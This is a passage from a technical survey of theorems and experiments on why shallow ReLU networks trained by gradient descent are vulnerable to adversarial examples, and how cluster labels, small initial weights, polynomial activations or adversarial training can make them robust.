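No other direction works with a shorter perturbation. The network with one neuron per cluster and biases of −2 keeps a positive output until the perturbation is √d/2 long, so averaging reduces the distance by a factor of √k/2. Li and colleagues prove that this second network withstands perturbations of length √d/3 at nearly all new inputs, which is stronger than the √d/8 guarantee for the same function up to a positive factor.

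For d = 10,000 and k = 100, the averaging network's boundary is 10 away from a centre, while the other network is safe up to 50. These sizes are far outside the theorem's conditions and only illustrate the orders of magnitude. The perturbation of length 10 removes 0.01 of each of the 50 positive centres and adds 0.01 of each of the 50 negative ones. The input still contains 99 per cent of its own centre and is far from every other centre, so its true label has not changed. But the first neuron now receives 0.99 − 49 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the second receives 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

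A network can be fragile even without averaging within each neuron. If it has a separate neuron σ(μⱼ·x/d) for every cluster but no biases, it has the same weakness as the earlier toy network without biases. Its boundary is √(d/(1 + k/2)) away from a centre, or about 14 in the example. Giving each cluster its own neuron therefore increases the distance by less than a factor of √2. Most of the robustness comes from the biases, which keep the neurons of other clusters well below their thresholds.

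### Training on cluster labels

Giving each cluster its own label might prevent averaging if averaging arises because all positive clusters share a label. Li and colleagues proved that this works in their model. The network has k outputs, one per cluster, and each output is the average of a few ReLU neurons without biases. The softmax function turns the outputs f₁, …, fₖ into probabilities proportional to exp(fⱼ), and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct cluster. The two-class output is the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones.

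Under the same conditions on d and n, gradient descent aligns each neuron with the centre of its own cluster. On nearly all new inputs, the resulting two-class classifier is accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/10. It doesn't need biases, because the exponentials in the softmax have a similar effect. Once training has made the outputs large enough, one large output outweighs a hundred slightly raised ones.

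When k = 100, the guarantee of √d/10 equals the averaging network's distance of √(d/k), so the two theorems alone do not show an improvement. A direct calculation shows one if the neurons point exactly along the centres and training has made the outputs very large. The boundary is then halfway between two centres of opposite class, at a distance of √(d/2) from each.

| Network, with distance measured at a cluster centre | Formula | d = 10,000, k = 100 | d = 3,072, k = 10 |
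|---|---|---|---|
| Two averaging neurons | √(d/k) | 10 | 17.5 |
| One neuron per cluster, no biases, outputs added up | √(d/(1 + k/2)) | 14 | 22.6 |
| One neuron per cluster, with biases | √d/2 | 50 | 27.7 |
| One output per cluster, combined by softmax | √(d/2) | 71 | 39.2 |

### Experiments on synthetic and image data

The last column has the sizes that Li and colleagues used for their synthetic data. They drew 1,000 examples from ten clusters, five of each class, and trained ten neurons for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. This problem is much smaller than those the theorem covers, since with k = 10, k¹⁰ is ten billion and k⁷ is ten million. Averaging still appeared when they trained with two labels, as each neuron had nearly the same cosine with all five centres of its class and smaller cosines with the other five. When they used ten labels instead, each neuron aligned with a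 single centre. The two-label network had exactly as many neurons as the robust construction needs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the averaging.

The averaging persisted with a larger training set of 50,000 examples, with centres of unequal length (the longest more than twice the shortest), and with centres half or twice as large relative to the noise. Li and colleagues conclude from runs with larger learning rates and initial weights that both need to be small for averaging to occur. This limits averaging as an explanation of fragility, because the KKT theorem makes no assumption about the starting weights. A network that starts from larger weights may avoid averaging in its individual neurons and still be fragile if it trains for long enough.

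For images, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, into two groups of five. They took a deep network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a depth-two network of 30 neurons, and trained only the new part. The cosines showed the same contrast between two labels and ten. The experiment tests a shallow network on features that already group the images by class, so it doesn't show that raw pixels form suitable clusters.

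They then measured robust accuracy under PGD attacks with perturbations of increasing Euclidean length on the synthetic data, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where the two classes were even and odd digits. They trained deep ResNet18 networks from scratch on the two image data sets. On all three data sets, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than those trained with two labels. The same was true on the image data when they limited the largest change to any coordinate instead of the Euclidean length.

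The comparison doesn't quite test the theorem, though, because the theorem uses softmax probabilities. To get two classes from ten outputs, Li and colleagues instead added up the raw outputs of the positive classes and subtracted those of the negative ones. If the synthetic network's neurons pointed exactly along the centres, this choice would put the boundary at a distance of 22.6 instead of 39.2, only slightly farther than the averaging network's 17.5. The experiment therefore probably understates how much cluster labels can help on such data. The robust accuracies are also only upper limits, as they are whenever robustness is measured with an attack.

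Another experiment used adversarial training with the two original labels and 100 neurons. It worked best when the training attacks had length 40, about half the distance between two centres. The neurons then partly separated the clusters, and the network became much more robust, though slightly less so than the one trained with ten labels.

### Labels, optimiser or architecture

In the cluster model, the clusters are far apart and a robust depth-two network exists with one neuron per cluster, so neither the data nor the number of neurons explains why a trained network is fragile. The labels do matter, since the same optimiser finds a fragile network with two labels and a robust one with k labels.

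But cluster labels alone do not rule out a fragile solution. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which output j is σ((μⱼ + Σ μₗ)·x), where the sum is over all clusters in the same class as j. At the centre of a cluster, the correct output is 2d, the other outputs of its class are d, and those of the opposite class are 0. The network identifies the cluster correctly and has almost no loss, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) along u flips the predicted class. Gradient descent could have found this solution but did not, so explaining the robust network also requires the tendency of gradient descent that produces the fragile network when there are two labels.

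Changing the activation function can also make training produce a robust network on clustered data, even with two labels. These theorems cover only gradient descent on a particular loss, with two labels and ReLU neurons, so they don't show that gradient descent causes adversarial examples in general.

Cluster labels are also a limited remedy in practice. The image experiments had finer labels because the experimenters had merged known classes. In an ordinary ten-class problem, someone would have to know what the clusters within the classes are in order to label them. GoogLeNet distinguishes 1,000 classes and is still easy to fool. That may be because each class contains many clusters of its own, but the theorems don't establish this. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Sitawarin and colleagues in which labelling the parts of objects made image classifiers more robust, which is consistent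 with the idea that finer labels help.

### What nearly perpendicular centres exclude

The condition on the centres gets stricter as the number of clusters, k, grows. Even without noise, it requires the cosine between any two centres to be at most about 1/(10k), or 0.001 for a hundred clusters. Random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.01, ten times that limit. Raw photographs are much further from meeting the condition because pixel values are never negative, so the average images of any two classes have a large positive inner product unless one first subtracts a common mean.

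With few clusters, the centres may be more strongly correlated, but then the theorem shows little, because √(d/k) is much smaller than √d only when k is large. For k = 2, each class has only one centre, and averaging puts the boundary halfway between the two, as far from both as possible.

The condition also implies that a linear rule, the sign of u·x, classifies nearly all the data correctly. This excludes some of the problems for which one would want a hidden layer. Suppose the positive clusters have centres v and −v and the negative ones have centres w and −w, with v and w perpendicular. The average of each class is zero, so an averaging network cannot classify these data, and training has to find a different kind of network. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including data that no linear rule can separate, but their proof doesn't extend to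 that case.

The Gaussian noise spreads the data over all d dimensions, and the adversarial direction u is a combination of the centres, so the attack uses directions in which the training data differ between classes. When the data are instead confined to a subspace, the training inputs do not vary in the directions orthogonal to it, and gradient descent on the loss leaves the first-layer weights' components in those directions at their initial values.

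## Proofs for data confined to a subspace

Gradient descent updates a neuron's weight vector by adding multiples of the training inputs, so if a coordinate is zero in every training input, the weights on it never change. In MNIST, for example, some pixels at the edge are black in every image. A depth-two network trained on these images keeps its random initial weights on those pixels, so making the pixels slightly brighter changes the output in a way that training did not control.

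*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) turned this observation into theorems. The inputs all lie in a flat subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ unused directions. The subspace can have any orientation, because the random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction and rotating the data just rotates the weights throughout training. The theorems don't limit the number of examples, how close together they are, or how far training moves the weights within the subspace. In these respects they assume much less than the results on lazy training and on nearly perpendicular inputs.

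### The slope in the unused directions

Training changes only the hidden weight vectors wᵢ, which are initially drawn independently from N(0, I/d). The output weights are fixed at ±1/√m, and there are no biases. Let vᵢ be the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace. Training neither changes vᵢ nor depends on it, because vᵢ doesn't affect the output at any input in the subspace. After training, the vᵢ are therefore still independent random vectors, unrelated to anything the network has learned, including which neurons are active at a given input x in the subspace.

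If s neurons are active at x, the gradient's component in the unused directions is the sum of aᵢvᵢ over those neurons. By the same calculation as for an untrained network, s terms of squared length about ℓ/(md) give a sum of length about √(sℓ/(md)). The theorem guarantees a length of at least

√(sℓ/(2md)),

and the probability of failure is at most exp(−ℓ/16).

Suppose d = 784 and the data lie in a subspace of 32 dimensions, so that ℓ = 752. If half the neurons are active, the guaranteed slope is 0.49 and the typical slope is 0.69, almost the same as before training. Separating the data requires a much smaller slope. Two perpendicular inputs of length 28 are about 40 apart, so an average slope of 0.05 between them is enough to take the output from 1 to −1.

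Setting every vᵢ to zero would leave the network's output unchanged on the subspace and stop it from varying in the unused directions, so neither the data nor the width makes this weakness inevitable. The weakness comes from the random initialization, and training does not remove it.

### One direction for the whole subspace

A steep slope doesn't guarantee a flip, because neurons may switch on the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about the direction

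u = Σᵢ sign(aᵢ)vᵢ.

The attacker subtracts a multiple of u from an input with a positive output and adds it to one with a negative output. Let s′ be the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to f(x). With high probability, a perturbation no longer than

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/s′) · √(d/ℓ)

flips the output. The random events in the proof involve only the vᵢ, so the same direction works at every point of the subspace where s′ is at least 1.

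The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). To see why, suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker subtracts αu. The input to neuron i then changes by −α · sign(aᵢ)‖vᵢ‖², plus a random amount from the inner products of vᵢ with the other m − 1 vectors. The systematic part has size αℓ/d. It lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input to every other neuron, as the attacker wants. The random part has typical size α√(ℓ(m − 1))/d, which is smaller only if ℓ exceeds m − 1. The logarithmic factor ensures that this holds for all m neurons at once.

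The proof makes no assumption about how close each neuron is to its threshold after training, so it needs every neuron to move in the direction that lowers the output. Following the gradient would not guarantee this because the gradient includes only the active neurons. Inactive neurons with positive output weights could switch on and raise the output again.

With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, the condition allows three neurons but not four. For three neurons, one of them active with the opposite sign, and an output of 1, the bound is about 35, which is greater than the length of the input. With 1,000 neurons, the random part is larger than the systematic part, and about a fifth of the neurons would move the wrong way. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. For networks of realistic width, the steep slope is proved, but the evidence for flips comes from experiments.

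### How the length of training matters

In both results, the distance to the boundary grows in proportion to |f(x)|. Training raises |f(x)| at the training inputs, while the slope in the unused directions stays about the same. The table uses the typical slope of 0.69 from the example and assumes that few neurons switch.

| Output at x | Logistic loss at x | Estimated distance to the boundary | Share of the input's length |
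|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 14 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 29 | 103% |

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the weakness disappears if training converges fully. At a KKT point of the margin problem, every weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs, so it has no component outside the subspace. They attribute the weakness to finite training and large initial weights.

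This is correct about the limit, but the last row of the table shows how far away it is. Melamed and colleagues argue that after any number of steps polynomial in d, the smallest output on the training set is at most of order log²d, which is far below √d when d is large. At d = 784, log²d is about 44 and √d is 28, so the comparison is uninformative. The actual loss matters more at this size. At ordinary losses, the perturbations are short compared with the input but much longer than the 0.2 per cent that fools GoogLeNet.

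### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the initial weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the slope in the unused directions is, with high probability, at most

β√(2sℓ/m).

Choosing β = 1/(d√2) keeps the slope in the unused directions below 1/√d. For d = 784, this makes the initial weights about 40 times smaller than usual and the slope at most 0.036, so a perturbation in those directions needs an estimated length of at least 28, the length of the input, to flip an output of 1. This estimate ignores neurons that switch on along the way, but a standard bound on random matrices can account for them. With 1,000 neurons, the bound shows that the slope stays below about 0.053 whichever neurons are active, so no perturbation in the unused directions shorter than about 18 flips an output of 1.

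Weight decay adds ½λΣ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss. The original loss has no gradient in the unused directions, so each step of size η simply multiplies vᵢ by 1 − ηλ. After T steps from the usual start, the slope is at most

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ√(2sℓ/(md)).

With ηλ = 0.0001, about 37,000 steps shrink it by a factor of 40, as much as the smaller start does.

Neither remedy offers the same protection within the subspace, where training keeps moving the weights towards values that fit the labels. The feature averaging described in the previous section even depends on small initial weights, and the attack on it moves along combinations of cluster centres, which lie within the subspace. Small initial weights can therefore remove the weakness outside the subspace and still lead to a network that is vulnerable to attack inside it.

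### Experiments on flat data

Melamed and colleagues first trained networks on seven points on a line in the plane and on a grid of 25 points on a plane in three dimensions, both simple enough to plot. They trained both layers, with biases, until the output margin reached a fixed value. After ordinary training on the seven points, the decision boundary passed close to the data in the direction perpendicular to the line. When they divided the initial weights by three or added weight decay, the boundary was much farther away. A network with five layers of weights behaved similarly.

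A larger experiment used a three-layer network and two data sets with 784 coordinates. One was a set of random points on a sphere within a 28-dimensional subspace. The other was MNIST projected onto the 32 perpendicular directions in which its images vary most (its principal components). The first layer's initial weights were divided by various factors before training, and the trained network was then attacked with PGD at 200 randomly chosen points. One version of the attack could move points in any direction, another only within the subspace, and a third only perpendicular to it.

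With smaller initial weights, the unrestricted attack and the attack in the unused directions had to move the images farther to succeed. The attack within the subspace was almost unaffected, as the theory predicts. However, the MNIST images had been projected to lie exactly in a subspace, so the experiment tests the mechanism on image-like data but does not show that it explains fragility on the original images.

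### The dimpled manifold hypothesis

The theorems followed an experimental hypothesis that Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed for networks in general in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They start from the common view that natural images lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. According to the hypothesis, training first pulls the decision boundary very close to this surface, a process they call clinging. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each example is on the correct side. An adversarial perturbation crosses the boundary by leaving the surface at roughly a right angle, which would explain why it is short and looks like noise instead of the other class.

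They observed both phases in depth-two networks with 4,000 neurons, trained on points from a line in two dimensions and from a plane in three. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But that distance was already small before training, as expected from the results on random weights, so clinging is harder to identify in high dimensions.

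To test the hypothesis on images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They then restricted PGD to directions along the approximate manifold or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1 to 3 per cent longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the manifold needed much longer perturbations. The last column of the table gives a benchmark they computed for random vectors, which is the ratio between the two attacks for a linear classifier whose gradient points in a random direction.

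| Data set | Input dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Attack along the manifold, relative to unrestricted | Random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The ratio exceeds the benchmark only on CIFAR-10. Almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with so few dimensions, so these results don't confirm the hypothesis that training develops especially steep slopes away from the manifold. They fit the theorems of Melamed and colleagues at least as well, because in those theorems the steep slopes are left over from the random initialization.

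The approximation of the manifold is also coarse. The average distance between the original image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks needed perturbations of only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15, respectively. The experiments therefore compare directions, and can't show that the original image is on the manifold and the adversarial example is off it.

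Later measurements complicate the idea that the decision boundary lies like a sheet along the data. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around CIFAR-10 test images for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. In normally trained deep networks, they found about 50 before the perturbations became noticeable. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a nearly flat sheet for each of the nine wrong answers would account for only about nine of these directions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a different geometric explanation, that the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class fill such a large region of the input space that every image is close to every class's region, whereas the natural images of a class form a set of only about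 20 dimensions.

### Perturbations that transfer

Leftover random weights also do not explain why adversarial examples often work on separately trained networks. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, proved that if two depth-two networks start from different random weights, the cosine between their gradients in the unused directions is only of order 1/√ℓ. For ℓ = 752 that is about 0.04, so a perturbation that exploits one network's leftover weights has almost no effect on the other. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer between networks as the main open problem for their hypothesis and suggest that the common shape of the image manifold may explain it.

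A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues raises the same difficulty. They altered each training image so that one network misclassified it, labelled it with that wrong class, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network still classified many unaltered test images correctly. If the alterations had exploited only the first network's leftover weights, they would have taught the second network nothing useful about unaltered images. Shamir and colleagues argue that this happened because the two networks end up with almost the same boundary. If one pictures the image surface as horizontal, both boundaries pass slightly below the original images of one class and slightly above those of the other. This explanation requires training to place the boundary similarly each time, which doesn't follow from the theorem about leftover weights.

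### How flat real images are

Melamed and colleagues support the assumption of a flat subspace with the principal components of two image collections. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 components contain 95 per cent of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. But the theorem requires the data to lie entirely within the subspace. The remaining 5 per cent of the variance corresponds to a component about 22 per cent as long as a typical image's deviation from the average, since √0.05 ≈ 0.22. This component is small relative to the image's variation but large compared with many adversarial perturbations. The weights receive a weak gradient in these directions at every step, and may move far over a long training run.

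The images also appear to lie on a curved surface. Haldar, Xing and Song used three methods to estimate the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and got between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10. These estimates are far below the 153 and 216 principal components, as one would expect of a low-dimensional surface that bends through many directions.

The proof does not work for curved data because a direction perpendicular to the data at one point may run along the data at another. A circle in the plane is one-dimensional, but its points lie in every direction from the centre, so training on them can change every component of a weight vector. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already modelled each class as its own low-dimensional manifold, but Melamed and colleagues left the case of curved data open for trained depth-two networks. They ask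 which conditions on the manifold, the data and the network guarantee a short adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the manifold at a given point.

Some adversarial examples stay on the data manifold. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) approximates curved class manifolds and finds images on them that fool a classifier. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) listed leaving the manifold as one of several hypotheses for why adversarial examples exist, with no consensus on any of them.

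### Shifted clusters and weakly used directions

Haldar, Xing and Song extended the theory to data that lie on several parallel flat pieces. The clusters have nearly perpendicular centres within a subspace, and each cluster has its own random shift that points partly out of that subspace. At a KKT point, the trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but a perturbation within the subspace can flip its output, and so can one perpendicular to the subspace. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the largest change that the perpendicular perturbation makes to any coordinate tends to zero, while its guaranteed Euclidean length levels off at a value similar to or slightly above the length of the perturbation within the subspace.

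Here the shifts differ between clusters, so the extra directions carry information about the label, and training gives them weight. The mechanism therefore resembles feature averaging more than leftover random weights. This fits the simulations, in which smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly.

Grey borders add pixels to MNIST images without adding information. Convolutional networks trained on the bordered images were easier to fool, although the effect levelled off. Deep networks that distinguished dogs from churches were more fragile at higher resolutions, even though the estimated local dimension of the images hardly changed. Both experiments support a link between extra dimensions and fragility, but in networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

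Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, point out that projecting images onto their principal components before training has not made networks robust in practice. Such projections should remove most adversarial examples if unused dimensions are the main cause. Haldar and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise from directions in which the data vary little but which the classifier needs. In their example, wing length separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, and only a beak distinguishes them.

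Gradient descent learns such a feature slowly. The direction with the most variance limits the step size, because larger steps would overshoot there. If another direction has a hundredth of the variance, each step removes only about 1 per cent of the remaining error in that direction. A classifier can therefore be accurate long before its boundary is well placed there. Haldar and colleagues prove versions of this for logistic regression and for depth-two networks without an activation function, so the proof doesn't cover ReLU networks. In their experiments, much longer training made networks considerably more robust without adversarial examples in the training data. So did second-order methods, which adjust the step to the curvature of the loss in each direction.

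## Training that does produce robust shallow networks

The theorems on clustered data show that gradient flow makes ReLU networks fragile, even though robust networks exist. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) kept the clusters, the two labels and gradient flow, and changed only the activation. They gave evidence that training then produces a robust network without training on adversarial examples. They proved this a year later under further conditions.

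### An activation that keeps clusters apart

In a polynomial ReLU (pReLU) network, neuron i adds

aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)ᵖ / ‖wᵢ‖ᵖ⁻¹

to the output. There are no biases, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. The division keeps a neuron's contribution proportional to the length of its weight vector, whatever the value of p. Min and Vidal scale the data so that the cluster centres have length 1. For an input of length 1, a pReLU neuron gives the ReLU's output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between wᵢ and x. With p = 3, a neuron at cosine 0.1 to the input therefore keeps only 1 per cent of its ReLU output, while one that points straight at the input keeps all of it.

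This changes the direction in which neurons turn early in training. If all weights start very small, the neurons first turn while staying short, and every example has about the same influence, as in feature averaging. With one training example at each centre, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards

Σⱼ yⱼ cos(μⱼ, w)ᵖ⁻¹ μⱼ,

where the sum covers the clusters on which the neuron is active. With p = 1, all these clusters pull equally hard. With p = 3, the pull grows with the square of the cosine, so the nearest cluster pulls hardest.

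If a neuron lies between two positive clusters with perpendicular centres, 30° from the first centre and 60° from the second, the way it turns depends on p. With p = 1, it turns towards the average of the two centres, at 45°. With p = 2, the clusters' combined pull points along the neuron, so it doesn't turn. With p = 3, the first cluster pulls three times as hard as the second, and the combined pull points about 18° from the first centre, so the neuron turns towards that centre.

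The dividing line is p = 2 for any number of perpendicular centres. The squared cosines between a weight vector and the centres sum to at most 1, so a neuron that points at the average of 50 centres has a cosine of 1/√50, or about 0.14, with each. The table compares this neuron with one that points at a single centre. Both have weight vectors of length 1, and each neuron's outputs are summed over the 50 centres. The last column uses the earlier scale, with d = 10,000, centres of length 100 and k = 100 clusters.

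| p | Total output, neuron at the average | Total output, neuron at one centre | Distance to the boundary with one neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1 | 71 |

With the plain ReLU, averaging gives the most output for a given weight length. With p = 3, it gives the least.

The last column shows that the power p also protects against attacks that combine small changes along many centres. In a ReLU network with one neuron per cluster and no biases, an attacker can cancel an output of 1 by raising the input's component along each of the 50 opposite centres by 0.02. With p = 3, each increase adds only 0.02³, for a total of 0.0004. The shortest successful perturbation then goes halfway to a single opposite centre. The power suppresses small components, as large biases do in the robust ReLU construction.

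### What the proof requires

The 2024 paper proved robustness only for a network that someone constructs with one pReLU neuron per cluster, and conjectured that gradient flow finds it. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for p > 2. (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is the cluster model with Gaussian noise.)

They also determined the greatest robustness that any classifier can have on these data. An attacker can shift inputs from a positive cluster by half the vector from its centre to the centre of a negative cluster, and shift inputs from the negative cluster by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two sets of shifted inputs then have the same distribution, so any label a classifier gives to a shifted point is wrong for one of the two clusters. If the classes have equally many clusters, an attacker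 with perturbations of length √(d/2) can therefore make any classifier wrong on at least half of the inputs. This limit comes from the data alone, but it doesn't make small adversarial perturbations inevitable, because √(d/2) is about 71 when the centres have length 100.

By the theorem, gradient flow on a pReLU network comes close to this limit under the following conditions, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate on the earlier scale.

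- The centres are exactly perpendicular and equally long, and τ is small enough. The noise is about τ times as long as a centre.
- Both the dimension and the number of examples per cluster are at least of order 1/τ², up to logarithmic factors. Every cluster has equally many examples, and far fewer than exp(1/τ²).
- Training minimises the squared difference between output and label.
- Each output weight starts with the same magnitude as its neuron's weight vector, and the initial weights are of order τ⁸ᵏ.
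- For every cluster, at least one neuron with the right sign starts closer in angle to that centre than to the other centres of its class. No neuron starts near the border between two centres' regions.

With τ = 0.1, ten clusters and the unspecified constants set to 1, the initial weights would have to be about 10⁻⁸⁰. The last condition also excludes ordinary random initialization. In high dimension, a random weight vector makes nearly the same angle with every centre, and which one it turns towards may depend on the training sample. Min and Vidal found in experiments that training from random weights still reaches the robust classifier.

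Once each neuron points at a centre, the proof uses S, the total squared length of the weight vectors that point at one particular centre. At that centre, the network's output is S or −S, depending on the class. S grows at a rate close to S(1 − S), so it levels off near 1, where the output matches the label. For a stretch of training time that gets longer as τ shrinks, the network is guaranteed to withstand perturbations of length up to √(d/2) minus a term of order τ^(2/p)√d. For τ = 0.1, p = 3 and d = 10,000, again with constants set to 1, this term is about 22, while √(d/2) is about 71. A larger p weakens the guarantee, although it separates the clusters more sharply.

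The theorem of Frei and colleagues about fragile ReLU networks also covers such tight clusters, but for the exponential or logistic loss and infinitely long training, so the two theorems differ in more than the activation. A direct comparison by Min and Vidal supports the role of the activation. When trained on 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 nearly reached the best possible robustness, while a depth-two ReLU network with 200 neurons, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier did not come close.

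Min and Vidal's result shows that whether gradient descent leads to fragile solutions depends on the network, but it doesn't refute the theorems on ReLU networks. Robustness still requires small initial weights, because tightly clustered data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and large weight components left outside it after training would make a pReLU network fragile too.

### The polynomial activation on images

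The 2024 experiments first tested the mechanism by training a network of 2,000 neurons on data in ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The dominant neurons pointed toward the two class averages when p = 1 and toward the ten cluster centres when p = 3. Training took 200,000 passes through the data, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁷.

Min and Vidal trained networks of 500 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They started from ordinary random weights and used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They also subtracted the average image and scaled every image to the same length. The scaling matters because doubling an input's length multiplies a neuron's output by eight when p = 3. As p increased, the networks became more robust to a strong gradient attack, and their accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than the ReLU network's.

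However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the improvement comes from more varied hidden outputs, which they measured but did not analyse theoretically. It also appeared when the network had to recognise all ten digits, a task without the merged classes that motivate the theory. All these robustness figures come from attacks. The mixed-integer method that checks ReLU networks exactly doesn't apply directly, because a pReLU network with p > 1 isn't piecewise linear.

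In a second test, Min and Vidal used Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, and merged the classes at random into ten groups. A pretrained deep network turned each photograph into a list of features, and they trained only the pReLU network on top. Accuracy and robustness again rose with p. The features of such deep networks form much clearer clusters than pixels do. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such approximate clusters to derive robustness certificates.

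### How slowly the boundary reaches its best position

Training that converges to a robust network may still take very long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, by Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), measures the delay in a network with two neurons,

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

whose input is a single number. The training set is x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. Once the average exponential loss is below ½, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with this boundary.

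Gradient descent with a fixed step size η gets there too, and its path is simple enough to calculate. After a while, neuron 1 is active only on the positive example and neuron 2 only on the negative one. Each step then adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant. For neuron 2, w₂ falls by as much as b₂ rises, so w₂ + b₂ stays constant. The boundary lies where the two neurons have equal outputs, at

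x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The two examples' outputs eventually grow at the same rate, after which the numerator hardly changes and approaches half the sum of the two constants. The denominator keeps growing, but ever more slowly, because each training step is proportional to exp(−output), so the output grows only like ln t after t steps. For almost every starting point that satisfies the condition on the loss, the gap between the actual and the best distance therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t.

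If the gap is proportional to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, halving it requires squaring t. Halving the gap from step 10⁶ therefore takes until about step 10¹², which is 12 days at a million steps per second. Halving it again would take until step 10²⁴, or about 32 billion years at the same speed.

The following table applies the update rules to a start with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2, no biases and η = 0.05.

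| Step | Boundary x* | Distance to the nearer training point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 10⁶ | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 10¹² | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With zero biases, the boundary starts in the best position. Training first moves it away, because the neuron with the smaller output changes faster, and then slowly brings it back. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that this happens with a fixed positive probability under a standard random initialization. They also ran 10,000 trials, of which 2,368 reached a small loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator approaches a value of at least 1. Reducing the gap to 0.01 then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps.

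The table also shows that a network can converge slowly and still be robust. The network never falls more than about a fifth short of the best distance, even though its start is less balanced than most. In a typical successful run, the gap at step 10⁶ is about 3 per cent. The theorem rules out reaching the exact optimum efficiently, but a network doesn't have to be optimal to withstand large perturbations.

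Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, without proof, that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of a larger network. This is plausible for the convergence rate, because linear classifiers of any dimension also approach their best margin like 1/ln t under the same kind of loss. It is less convincing for the size of the gap. In a wide network, other neurons help to place the boundary, and random imbalances between many neurons would partly cancel, so the gap would be smaller even if it closed just as slowly.

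The rate also depends on the training method. With the squared loss, the weights don't have to grow forever, and Min and Vidal prove that gradient flow gets close to the best robustness in a time that grows only logarithmically as τ shrinks. For linear classifiers, scaling the step size by the loss improves the rate from 1/ln t to 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that such large steps could permanently switch off neurons in a ReLU network, and nobody has shown that training with them would lead to the same robust solution.

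### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training asks for robustness directly. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σⱼ max over ‖δⱼ‖ ≤ ε of loss(yⱼf(xⱼ + δⱼ)).

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation of each example, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, each training step runs an attack such as PGD on the current network and then updates the weights using the perturbed examples that the attack produces.

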